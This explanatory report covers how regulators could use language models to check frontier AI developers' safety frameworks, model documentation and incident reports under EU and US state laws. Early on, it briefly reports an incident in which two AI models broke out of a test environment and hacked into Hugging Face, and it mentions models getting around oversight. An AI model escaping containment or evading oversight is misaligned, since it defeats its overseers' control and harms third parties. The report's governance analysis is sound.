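# Using language models to review frontier AI developers' safety frameworks, model documentation and incident reports

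## What frontier developers must disclose, and who reads it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and to report serious incidents. The companies publish some of these documents on their websites and send others only to a regulator. Officials in small offices have to read both kinds.

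A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about a long document. A regulator could use one to check whether a filing covers everything the law lists, compare this year's version with last year's, test a claim against other records, or decide which incident report a person should read first. How well this works depends a good deal on the documents and on how loosely the laws describe them.

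### The documents

A safety framework is a company's standing document on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Most frameworks define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the company must add protections. Companies name these thresholds differently. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic uses codes such as CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons).

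The frameworks also differ in content. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing in seven. Some companies make firmer commitments than others. OpenAI states that it does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

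Model documentation covers a single model. Developers usually release a model card or system card alongside a new model, with its intended uses, test results and safeguards, and the new laws add formal counterparts. An incident report is a notice to a regulator that a model escaped control or caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Lawmakers had in mind events like those of July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

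Who may read what depends on the law:

| Document | Source of the duty | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53 (California) | Everyone, with redactions |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | Everyone, with redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | SB 53 | Cal OES staff who need to know |
| Critical safety incident report | SB 53 | Cal OES, which may pass it on |
| Technical documentation | AI Act (EU) | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
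| Information for downstream providers | AI Act | Companies that build on the model |
| Summary of training content | AI Act | Everyone |
| Safety and Security Framework, Model Report | Code of Practice (EU) | AI Office; the public sees a summary at most |
| Serious incident report | AI Act | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

### Duties in the European Union

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have two tiers, and a model's tier depends on how much computation was used to train it. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the Commission is reviewing that figure.

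Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template. Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

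An annex to the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. The list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, includes simple facts (release date, number of parameters, licence) and explanations of the main design choices, where the training data came from and how the provider filtered it, and how much computation and energy the training took. Providers of systemic-risk models must add their evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, a description of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The items required of all providers apply only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and the words "where applicable" recur through the annex. A blank entry may therefore be lawful, and the reader has to ask why it is blank.

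The European Commission's summary of the Act lists further duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must notify the Commission of each such model, and Article 55 requires them to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Providers may rely on the Code to show compliance until a European standard replaces it, and those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. The Code's Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which lists the items from the Act's annexes in one place and marks who is entitled to each. The Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models, commits signatories to two longer documents. The Safety and Security Framework is the European version of the safety framework. The Model Report applies that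 framework to a particular model, and the company sends it to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The Code is more exacting than most voluntary frameworks in places. For example, one clause that METR reproduces requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI Office therefore cannot assume that every provider's documents will follow the Code's layout.

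### Duties in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which legislators had before them that September, describes the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and prescribes no particular safety standard.

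A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying mitigations
- reviewing both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
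- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing all this internally
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The law requires a framework that "describes" how the developer handles the subjects on this list. A developer that wrote "we do not use outside assessors" would arguably meet the fifth requirement, because the law requires it to explain whether and how it uses them. Someone checking a framework against the list is therefore mostly checking whether the company has addressed a subject, and only sometimes whether it has made a commitment.

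The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers must state their website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They may put all this in a system card, where the required items can be scattered through a much longer document. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

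Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, also receives incident reports and risk-assessment summaries, both exempt from the state's public-records law. Developers must file incident reports by set deadlines, and members of the public may file them too. Large developers must submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, so its staff will have to classify them consistently.

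SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their own framework. A contradiction that a reviewer finds between a company's documents can therefore be evidence of a violation, though not every contradiction is one, because the law excepts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

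New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, but they differ in ways that matter for building a checklist. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and, unlike California, includes no whistleblower protections. Illinois requires third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it. The European rules are broader than all three state laws, covering smaller models and harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

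### Powers and penalties

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the European duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Its powers start with documents and extend to the models themselves. *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that providers have drawn up and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

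If that information is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model through the provider's technical interface or source code, and may appoint independent experts to do so (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may request that a provider come into compliance, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

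The AI Office's legal ground for evaluating a model to check compliance is that the documents fell short, so a careful record of what was missing from them supports the decision to evaluate. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

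The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. That date fits what Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv two days later, which was that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 1 September the Commission publicly confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

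Virkkunen's account suggests there were two different sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside security recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The copyright questions went to a larger group, more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal queries. A company that does not answer a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

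California's sanctions are milder. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, and leaves it to the state's Attorney General to sue. The law's experimental character helps explain this. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government the means to verify their claims.

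California's government already wants more than disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release from the Governor dated 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposes wider incident reporting and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These are recommendations, but two recently signed bills have the force of law. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. If the recommendations are adopted, regulators will have auditors' reports to read alongside the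 developers' own.

### The case for automating some of the reading

Press reports, including Stan's headline, have put the unit that polices the most advanced models at 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the whole AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Despite these small discrepancies, roughly seventy people cover both units, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts across them during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

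Outside observers doubt that this is enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Senior recruitment has also been slow. When Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* appeared, the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the office has since filled the adviser's post and gained a panel of 60 independent experts.

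Volume is a weaker argument for automation than it seems, because a team of 38 could read all twelve safety frameworks in a week. Comparing them takes more work. Checking all twelve against the ten matters in SB 53 requires 120 judgements, and every revision reopens some of them. Leading developers release or substantially update models several times a year, and each release brings a new transparency report in California and new documentation in Europe. Ten large developers on the default quarterly schedule would send Cal OES forty internal-use summaries a year. Incident reports arrive unpredictably, and the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

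The specialists who can judge these documents also have other work. The AI Office must hold compliance dialogues and evaluate models, and document review can't replace either. A language model could plausibly give specialists more time for this work by doing the first pass and the repetitive comparisons. Whether it does depends on how much of the first pass they have to redo.

### How a language model reads a document

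A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can handle at one time, counting the instructions, the document and its own answer. A 150-page system card, at 500 words a page, comes to about 100,000 tokens. That fits in the context windows of leading models, so a reviewer can give the model the whole document and the list of legal requirements, then ask about each requirement in turn. The model can still miss a detail deep inside a long text, though.

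For larger collections, such as every filing from one company over three years, reviewers often use retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage, along with the reviewer's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model only the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well for finding information, but it is risky to rely on it to show that something is missing. For example, a company might discuss the security of its model weights under the heading "asset protection". If the search misses that section, the model won't receive it and may report an omission that doesn't exist.

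Answers in free prose are slow to check, so reviewers can make the model fill in a form instead (structured output). For each required element (an item that a law or code says a document must contain), the model enters a verdict, an exact supporting quotation and its page number. An ordinary program then searches the document for the quotation and rejects the entry if the words don't match. This catches invented quotations, a form of hallucination (a statement that the model's sources don't support), but not genuine quotations that fail to answer the question. For example, "we take model security seriously" may well appear in the document, but it describes no security practice. A verdict of "absent" is even harder to check, because there is no quotation to look up.

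### Recall, precision and agreement

Standard measures in studies of such tools include recall, the share of real problems that a review finds, and precision, the share of flagged items that are real problems. If a batch of filings contains 40 real omissions and a model flags 50 items, 30 of which are real, its recall is 75% (30 of 40) and its precision is 60% (30 of 50). A regulator worried about missing something will want high recall. One with few staff will also care about precision, since a person has to look into every false alarm.

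Precision, the share of a model's warnings that are right, drops quickly when problems are rare. If 20 of 1,000 checked elements are missing, a model that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18 real omissions and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its warnings will be right. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would be correct in 980 of the 1,000 checks but miss every omission.

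Recall and precision presuppose that somebody knows the right answers. With legal documents the "right answer" is usually an expert's judgement, and experts differ, so researchers also measure how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The commonest such score is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 elements, and each marks 90 as present and 10 as absent. They agree on 85 that are present and 5 that are absent, which is 90% agreement. If they had assigned the same numbers of verdicts at random, they would still be expected to agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, so the agreement is much weaker than the raw 90% implies. Krippendorff's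 alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales such as "absent, partial, full".

Agreement between human raters gives a baseline for judging a model's score, although two raters can share a mistake. If two experienced lawyers reach an agreement score of only 0.6 on whether a framework "describes" its approach to outside assessment, a model that reaches 0.6 with one of them is doing about as well as a colleague would. The vagueness of the requirement may explain much of the remaining disagreement.

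## Deciding which filings may be given to a commercial model

An official who gives a filing to a commercial model sends a copy to another company's computers. The agency can't recall that copy, so before anyone uploads a file, it needs to decide which documents may go out. It has to consider the damage a leak would do, the law, and how the vendor handles the text. This is harder than in most government work because the leading vendors are themselves frontier developers.

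### What a leak would do

Published safety frameworks and model documentation carry no secrecy risk. Redacted public versions are almost as safe, but some PDF redactions are only black boxes drawn over text that is still in the file. The software that prepares a document for a model may extract that hidden text. Staff can test for this by copying the page into a text editor.

Unredacted filings can do damage if they leak. An account of how a developer guards its model weights would help a thief plan how to get past those protections. From detailed results of dangerous-capability tests, a hostile group could learn which model gives useful help with a pathogen, and perhaps how the testers got past its safeguards. Training methods matter mostly to rivals. Maienza, in *Trade secrets in the AI era*, explains that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it, which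 is why developers increasingly rely on trade secrets. The internal-use summaries that Cal OES receives may also describe models that the developer has not yet announced.

An incident report may describe a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed, or name a victim who hasn't gone public. Its sensitivity can fall within weeks, so the agency should revisit the label once the developer has fixed the flaw. If a whistleblower's submission leaks, the whistleblower could lose their job. Deleting their name often isn't enough to hide their identity, because only a handful of employees may know the facts in the submission.

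### Rules on the European side

Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. It also protects the regulator's inspections, investigations and audits. An official's questions about a document can therefore be confidential even when the document is public.

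Authorities must also maintain adequate cybersecurity and delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it. The article does not forbid using an outside service, and its duties arguably bind a vendor that processes filings for the AI Office. But the deletion duty is hard to reconcile with using a vendor that may keep some prompts for two years.

EU officials also owe a duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which continues after they leave their posts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends that duty to the outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission. In cases that may end in a fine, it lets the accused company see other companies' unredacted documents only through named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not use the documents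 for any other purpose. The regulation does not address officials' own use of language models to read files, but its restrictions show that the Commission considers few readers safe.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 as lopsided, arguing that companies can obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. The newer regulation partly addresses this. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document and to supply a non-confidential version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The non-confidential version is also safer to give to a model.

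### Rules in California

Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53. They must keep the unredacted version but do not have to file it with the state, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). California's reviewers will therefore do much of their work on documents that anyone can download.

The internal-use summaries are the main exception. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. A vendor's employee who reviews suspicious prompts would not qualify, so these summaries should not go to any service that allows such review.

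The rule for incident reports is looser. Cal OES may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Vendors are not on that list, though the agency's lawyers might conclude that a contractor working under its instructions does not count as a recipient.

The public-records exemption for incident reports and internal-use summaries also covers employees' whistleblower reports, but it does not authorise sending any of these to a vendor. Nor does it expressly cover a model's summary of a report, so staff should file such summaries with the original and keep them out of a general chat history. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, for calls to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, existing law separately protects the identities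 of the caller and the employer during the initial review.

Under trade-secret law on both continents, information generally stays protected only while it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. A careless upload could therefore destroy a filer's valuable trade secret, and it would make other developers more guarded. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" as the reason for confidentiality.

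### What happens to text sent to a vendor

The type of account matters most, and the riskiest thing an official can do is paste a confidential report into a personal chatbot account. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, people with personal accounts choose whether the company may train on their chats. Those terms do not apply to commercial, government or API use (an API lets an organisation's own software send requests to the model). OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in.

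Vendors that don't train on the text usually still store it. OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic's standard period is also 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. But if its classifiers flag a conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven.

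That exception matters more to an AI regulator than to most customers, because incident reports and system cards discuss subjects the classifiers are designed to detect, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade control. The most sensitive filings may therefore be the most likely to be stored for longer and read by a person at the vendor.

Under a zero-retention agreement, the vendor discards prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI grants these agreements case by case and, after notifying the customer in writing, may withdraw a model from one if it needs to investigate severe risks. The agreements don't cover OpenAI's file storage, batch processing or vector stores (hosted databases for retrieval), which keep content until the customer deletes it. An agency that wants to search several years of filings can keep the database on its own machines and use OpenAI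 only to convert passages into numbers, which zero retention covers.

Structured output poses a smaller risk, because OpenAI treats the blank form that the model fills in as "system data", which it may store outside the customer's chosen region. Officials should keep confidential facts out of the form's headings and instructions.

Anthropic has moved away from zero retention for its strongest models. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models on every cloud service that offers them. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company told customers that some attacks become visible only across many requests, and it expected the change to be unpopular. By default no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so when, for example, classifiers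 flag something. A tamper-proof log records each access (Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*).

Both companies are now building a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep the logs in the customer's cloud account and send warnings to the customer's staff. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns the type of suspicious activity but its staff do not see the text. In both systems the vendor's software still scans the text, so an agency would have to trust that software even if it no longer had to trust the vendor's employees.

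Subcontractors and cloud hosts add to the number of companies that handle a filing. For instance, OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests within a chosen region. Microsoft offers a European setting under which it may process prompts in any EU member state. Microsoft customers can also apply to change its abuse monitoring if they "don't have the right to permit" storage and human review (Microsoft). A regulator bound by professional secrecy has a good case for applying.

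US federal agencies generally have to use cloud services authorised under FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme. Anthropic lists its Claude for Government application, and Claude on Amazon's and Google's government clouds, at High, the strictest level. Anthropic's *Claude for government* says the company's own API has no authorisation. FedRAMP sets security controls but does not by itself guarantee zero retention. It does not bind Cal OES or the AI Office, which have their own procurement rules.

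### When a court orders the vendor to keep everything

A court order can override a vendor's promise to delete text. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention.

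OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order the judge filed on 9 October (Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). Later in October, OpenAI said that it was still storing some data from April to September but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A European regulator with an ordinary API account could therefore have had its prompts kept for months under an American court order in a dispute between two other parties.

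The plaintiffs then won access to some older logs. In January 2026 a district court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). That sample excluded business and API customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November (Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

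Zero retention protected customers best here, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. A contract promising deletion after 30 days would not have helped.

### When the vendor is the filer or its competitor

If the AI Office used Claude to read OpenAI's unredacted Model Report, OpenAI's trade secrets would pass through a direct competitor's systems. Using an OpenAI model instead would avoid this, but the prompts could show OpenAI which claims the office doubts and what it plans to ask next. The office would also be relying on OpenAI's product to judge OpenAI's compliance.

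The Commission already guards against this when it tests models. Under the July regulation, it may require a provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's access. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Neither rule covers the software that officials use to read documents, but an agency could sensibly adopt both as conditions of purchase.

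Renting the model through a cloud company does not fully remove the conflict. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all signed the Code of Practice, so they may submit filings too, and all three have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI. The agency should check the cloud company's interests as well as the model developer's.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
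| Public files only | All confidential filings | Staff read every confidential filing unaided |
| Redaction before upload | Passages that staff recognise as sensitive | Staff time, and the model can't assess what they removed |
| Contractual isolation | Stored text, and in most cases access by vendor staff | Negotiation and fewer features; the vendor's software still reads the text |
| Model on the agency's own machines | All text, from the vendor and its subcontractors | Hardware, engineers and the loss of the newest proprietary models |

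Starting with public files makes sense for any agency because it can learn how well a model performs without risking a leak. Redaction works best when the model can answer the question without the secret information. For example, staff can remove the names of security products and still ask whether a filing describes the developer's incident procedures. But if they remove the test scores, the model can't check whether a score crossed the developer's threshold.

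To run a model on its own machines, an agency needs an open-weight model, which others can download and run with the developer's permission. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 100 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text, more than an ordinary office computer has. The agency is also responsible for securing the server. California may eventually have a shared alternative in CalCompute, the public computing cluster that a consortium must plan under SB 53, but its stated purpose is research and innovation.

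### Routing four documents

Suppose the AI Office holds four documents about one developer. It has an ordinary API account and a zero-retention contract, both with a rival of that developer, and its own server running an open-weight model.

1. **The published safety framework (40 pages).** This can go to the ordinary account for a routine check against the Code. If an official suspects that the developer has broken a commitment, the questions become part of an investigation and the work moves to the office's server.
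2. **The unredacted Model Report (150 pages).** It describes the developer's security and its biological-weapons tests, so it stays on the office's server. If the local model struggles, the office can ask the developer for a non-confidential version and use the zero-retention contract for that.
3. **A serious incident report (five pages).** The developer has not yet fixed the flaw it describes. The local model can extract dates and affected systems, while an official reads the whole report the same day.
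4. **A whistleblower's letter (two pages).** No model reads it. A designated official can read two pages in a few minutes, so automation would save almost nothing and would leave another copy that could expose the writer.

If officials later combine the findings in one memo, they should handle it as strictly as the most sensitive document it draws on. If the memo repeats a detail from the letter, they should keep it off both commercial accounts, even if everything else in it is public.

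## Checking that a document contains what the law requires

A published safety framework is the safest document to start with. The task is simple to state: find out whether the framework covers everything on the law's list. A reviewer can do this in five steps:

1. Establish that the duty applies to this developer, this model and this date.
2. Split the provision into questions that each ask one thing.
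3. Have the language model answer each question with an exact quotation and its location.
4. Use an ordinary program to check that the quotation appears in the document.
5. Grade the answer as absent, mentioned, specific or adequate.

An official should do the first step and have the last word on the grades.

### Does the duty apply?

A framework rarely contains the facts that decide whether SB 53 covers the company that wrote it. One is the amount of computing power used to train the company's models. Under the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so further training can bring an older model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Another is revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, so a company can become a "large" developer on 1 January without changing its models.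 Whether the law requires a transparency report also depends on whether the developer has "deployed" the model, and giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count.

If an official asks a language model whether the law covers a company, the answer may rest on whatever the model's training data included. It is safer to keep a short register of which duties apply to each developer and model, from what date, and on what evidence. Some entries will be "unknown", and the check should stop at those until someone finds out whether the duty applies. The law's definitions may also change. The California Department of Technology is collecting public input on them, and its first recommendations to the Legislature are due by 1 January 2027.

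*OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example of what goes wrong without this step. The dataset divides 74 laws and policies into 12,985 rules, and an AI agent searched the web for real cases under each, returning 106,009 in total. SB 53 accounts for 1,501 of them, although it took effect only in January 2026. One of the SB 53 cases concerns Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023, about two years before the law took effect. In the entry, Mistral's model cards are criticised for saying little about safety testing, and the case is labelled "VIOLATES".

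The "rule" in that entry is one of the findings at the start of the Act, which explain why the Legislature thinks mandatory reporting is necessary but impose no duties. Even if this finding did impose a duty, it could not have bound Mistral nearly two years before the Act passed. The entry also doesn't establish that Mixtral's training exceeded 10^26 operations.

The dataset's quality check was not designed to catch this. The agent's instructions were to find eight to ten examples for each rule and, if it found no exact matches, to look for "closely analogous ones". Three doctoral students in computational linguistics then rated how relevant the rules were to a sample of the cases, and SB 53 scored 92%. Their rubric did not cover whether the law was in force or applied to the company. The benchmark that Hu and colleagues built from these cases also allows only two answers, "permitted" and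 "prohibited", so a model that recognised that the law did not apply could not give that answer.

A regulator can avoid the first mistake by building its checklist only from sentences about what a developer "shall" do. This leaves out the things developers "may" do under SB 53 and the disclosures they are "encouraged, but not required" to make.

### Splitting the provision into questions

Many of the ten framework elements in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bundle several requirements together. The element on deployment decisions, for example, covers risk assessments and mitigations, and it covers both releasing a model and using it extensively in-house. That makes four questions:

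- How does the developer review its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model?
- How does it review them when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house?
- How does it review the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy?
- How does it review their adequacy when deciding on extensive in-house use?

If the reviewer asks about every part of a required element in one question, the model may find a passage about testing before release and mark the whole element as covered.

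Each question also has to make sense to someone who doesn't have the statute. For example, the element on mitigations refers to assessments "undertaken pursuant to paragraph (2)", so the question should say that these are assessments of whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold. Anything the law makes optional should not get its own question, because a framework can leave it out. The law says that thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a framework with a single tier is not missing anything required.

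Split this way, the ten elements become about 25 questions, though another lawyer might divide them into 22 or 30. Reviewing twelve frameworks then takes about 300 answers. Having a lawyer approve the list and using the same list for every company matter more than the exact number, because a badly worded question will produce the same error in all twelve reviews.

### Finding and matching the quotation

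Searching and grading work better as separate requests. In the first, the model returns every passage relevant to the question. In the second, it grades those passages, using the surrounding paragraphs as context. If it does both at once, it may settle on an answer and then choose a quotation that supports it.

PDF files make exact matching awkward. In the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, the sentence listing the company's security measures runs across a page break. Software that extracts the text inserts the page footer into the sentence after "Mitigations include", so a model could quote the sentence perfectly and still fail the check.

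The program should remove headers and footers, join broken lines, and standardise quotation marks and hyphens before comparing text. It should not accept near matches, because a one-word difference can matter to the reviewer, such as the difference between "we will notify the authorities" and "we may notify the authorities".

The same xAI document has two sections numbered 2.3, so the model should give the page and heading as well as the section number when it cites a passage.

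### Three answers from one framework

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is a reasonable test case for SB 53. An earlier framework from xAI (2025) states that it complies with the Act, which suggests that the company considers itself covered. An official would still confirm its computing power and revenue. Here are three of the 25 questions, with the closest passages in the June 2026 framework:

| Question | Closest passage | Grade |
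|---|---|---|
| How does the developer protect its model weights from unauthorized transfer? | "encryption of model weights, role-based access controls, and real-time monitoring" | Specific |
| How does it assess catastrophic risk from internal use of its models? | It may run further tests if "the model's use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk" | Mentioned |
| How does it use third parties to assess catastrophic risk? | None | Absent |

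The answer on weights is rated "specific" because an auditor could visit the company and check each measure. xAI also names the security standard it follows (NIST 800-171) and lists insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats, which covers the law's "internal or external parties". xAI's sentence mentions only unauthorized transfer, while the law also mentions unauthorized modification, but access controls help prevent both.

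xAI recognises that building a model into its own systems can change the risk, but it does not explain how it assesses that risk, who approves internal use, or what it would do about a model that got around oversight inside the company. It does promise to go ahead with the "use" of a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, which a more generous reviewer could count in its favour. But the promise is general, so a rating of "mentioned" seems fair.

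A model is most likely to be misled on the third question. xAI refers to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, which are independent auditors' reports on a company's security controls. It also refers to "human expert red-teaming", without saying whether the experts work for xAI. Both sound like outside assessment, but an audit of security controls does not assess catastrophic risk, and the experts are not third parties if they work for xAI.

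### An item from the EU's form

The same method works for the Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice. The form's questions about training data follow the AI Act's annex, which requires providers to state where the data came from, how much there was, how they curated it and, where applicable, how they look for bias. Completed forms are not public, but the file containing xAI's December 2025 framework ends with a training-data disclosure written for another California law, AB 2013. The disclosure includes much of the same information.

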